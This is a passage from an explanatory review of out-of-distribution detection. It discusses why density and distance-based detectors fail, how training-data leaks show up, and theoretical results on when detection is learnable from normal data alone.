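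An AUROC below 50% is a sign of this failure, as is a plain grey image with a higher likelihood than the training images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also recommends comparing the likelihoods of the model's generated images with those of its training images, and comparing the model with a normal distribution or probabilistic PCA.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are built into common OOD methods, which don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distance measures how unusual the network's features are, and class probability measures uncertainty about which known class is correct. Training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

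Density has a similar limitation. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its density among OOD inputs to its density among normal ones, and a model of normal data estimates only the density among normal inputs. Suppose normal values have mean 0, OOD values have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal values detects the OOD ones with an AUROC of 86%, because it also assigns low likelihood to very low values, which are mostly normal. A model with its mean far below zero fits the normal data poorly but reaches 92%, because its likelihood falls steadily as values rise.

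Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about outlier images improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

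Performance improved only slowly as networks grew. Even with the largest network, a linear classifier trained on both normal and OOD features fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might still reduce it.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings. A classifier with access to OOD examples separated them from normal inputs with an AUROC of 87–100%, and no detector fitted only to normal data closed the gap. But one detector failed on a document benchmark because the supposedly new class, memos, was in the training data. Its AUROC for memos was 33%, and rose to 91% after Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network.

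A sign of such a leak is that a classifier trained with labels separates the "new" class almost perfectly while every ordinary detector stays below 65%. In controlled tests, this rule identified 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. A class that is new but hard to detect is usually harder for the labelled classifier to separate too.

Li and colleagues' argument has less force against extrapolation control. If an engineer wants to know whether a recipe is far from past recipes, distance is the right measure, provided that the chosen space retains the relevant variables. Neither distance nor a perfect OOD detector would establish whether the model's prediction is wrong.

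Wang and Xiao (2026) add a narrower warning about distance in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They moved each image's features towards the known classes and scored the image by the closest match along the way. This method cannot lower any image's score, but it can raise OOD scores more than normal ones. With settings chosen on ImageNet, the AUROC rose by 1.1 points on held-out ImageNet data and fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three other datasets. A gain that disappears on a second dataset is a sign of this problem. Wang and Xiao did not measure prediction error, so their work is only indirect evidence about how it relates to distance.

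### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector trained only on normal data is guaranteed to succeed. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest error possible within its family of rules. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of normal and OOD distributions under consideration.

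If any combination of normal and OOD data is possible, no useful family of rules meets this standard. Normal and OOD inputs may overlap, and the best way to treat the overlap depends on OOD data that the detector has never seen. Even if overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Detection can be learned under stronger assumptions. If only a finite number of distributions of normal inputs can occur and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the family of candidate detection rules meets a compatibility condition. For each distribution of normal inputs, the family must contain a rule that is nearly the best available both on those inputs and on every kind of OOD input that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

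In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the amount of data needed depend on the distributions instead of requiring a single rate. This turns several of the negative results into positive ones.

Suppose normal readings fall anywhere between 0 and 10 except in one gap, and OOD readings fall only in that gap. After 1,000 normal readings, neighbouring values are about 0.01 apart on average, so a gap of width 1 is obvious, but a gap of width 0.001 can't be told apart from the ordinary spacing between readings. Any particular gap can be found with enough readings, but narrower gaps need more of them, so no fixed number is enough to find every possible gap.

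The engineer doesn't know how wide the gap is, so they can't tell from normal data alone whether they have enough. If the detection rate for a known fault stays low as normal records accumulate, more normal data are unlikely to help soon, and the engineer needs a different statistic, another measurement or examples of the fault.
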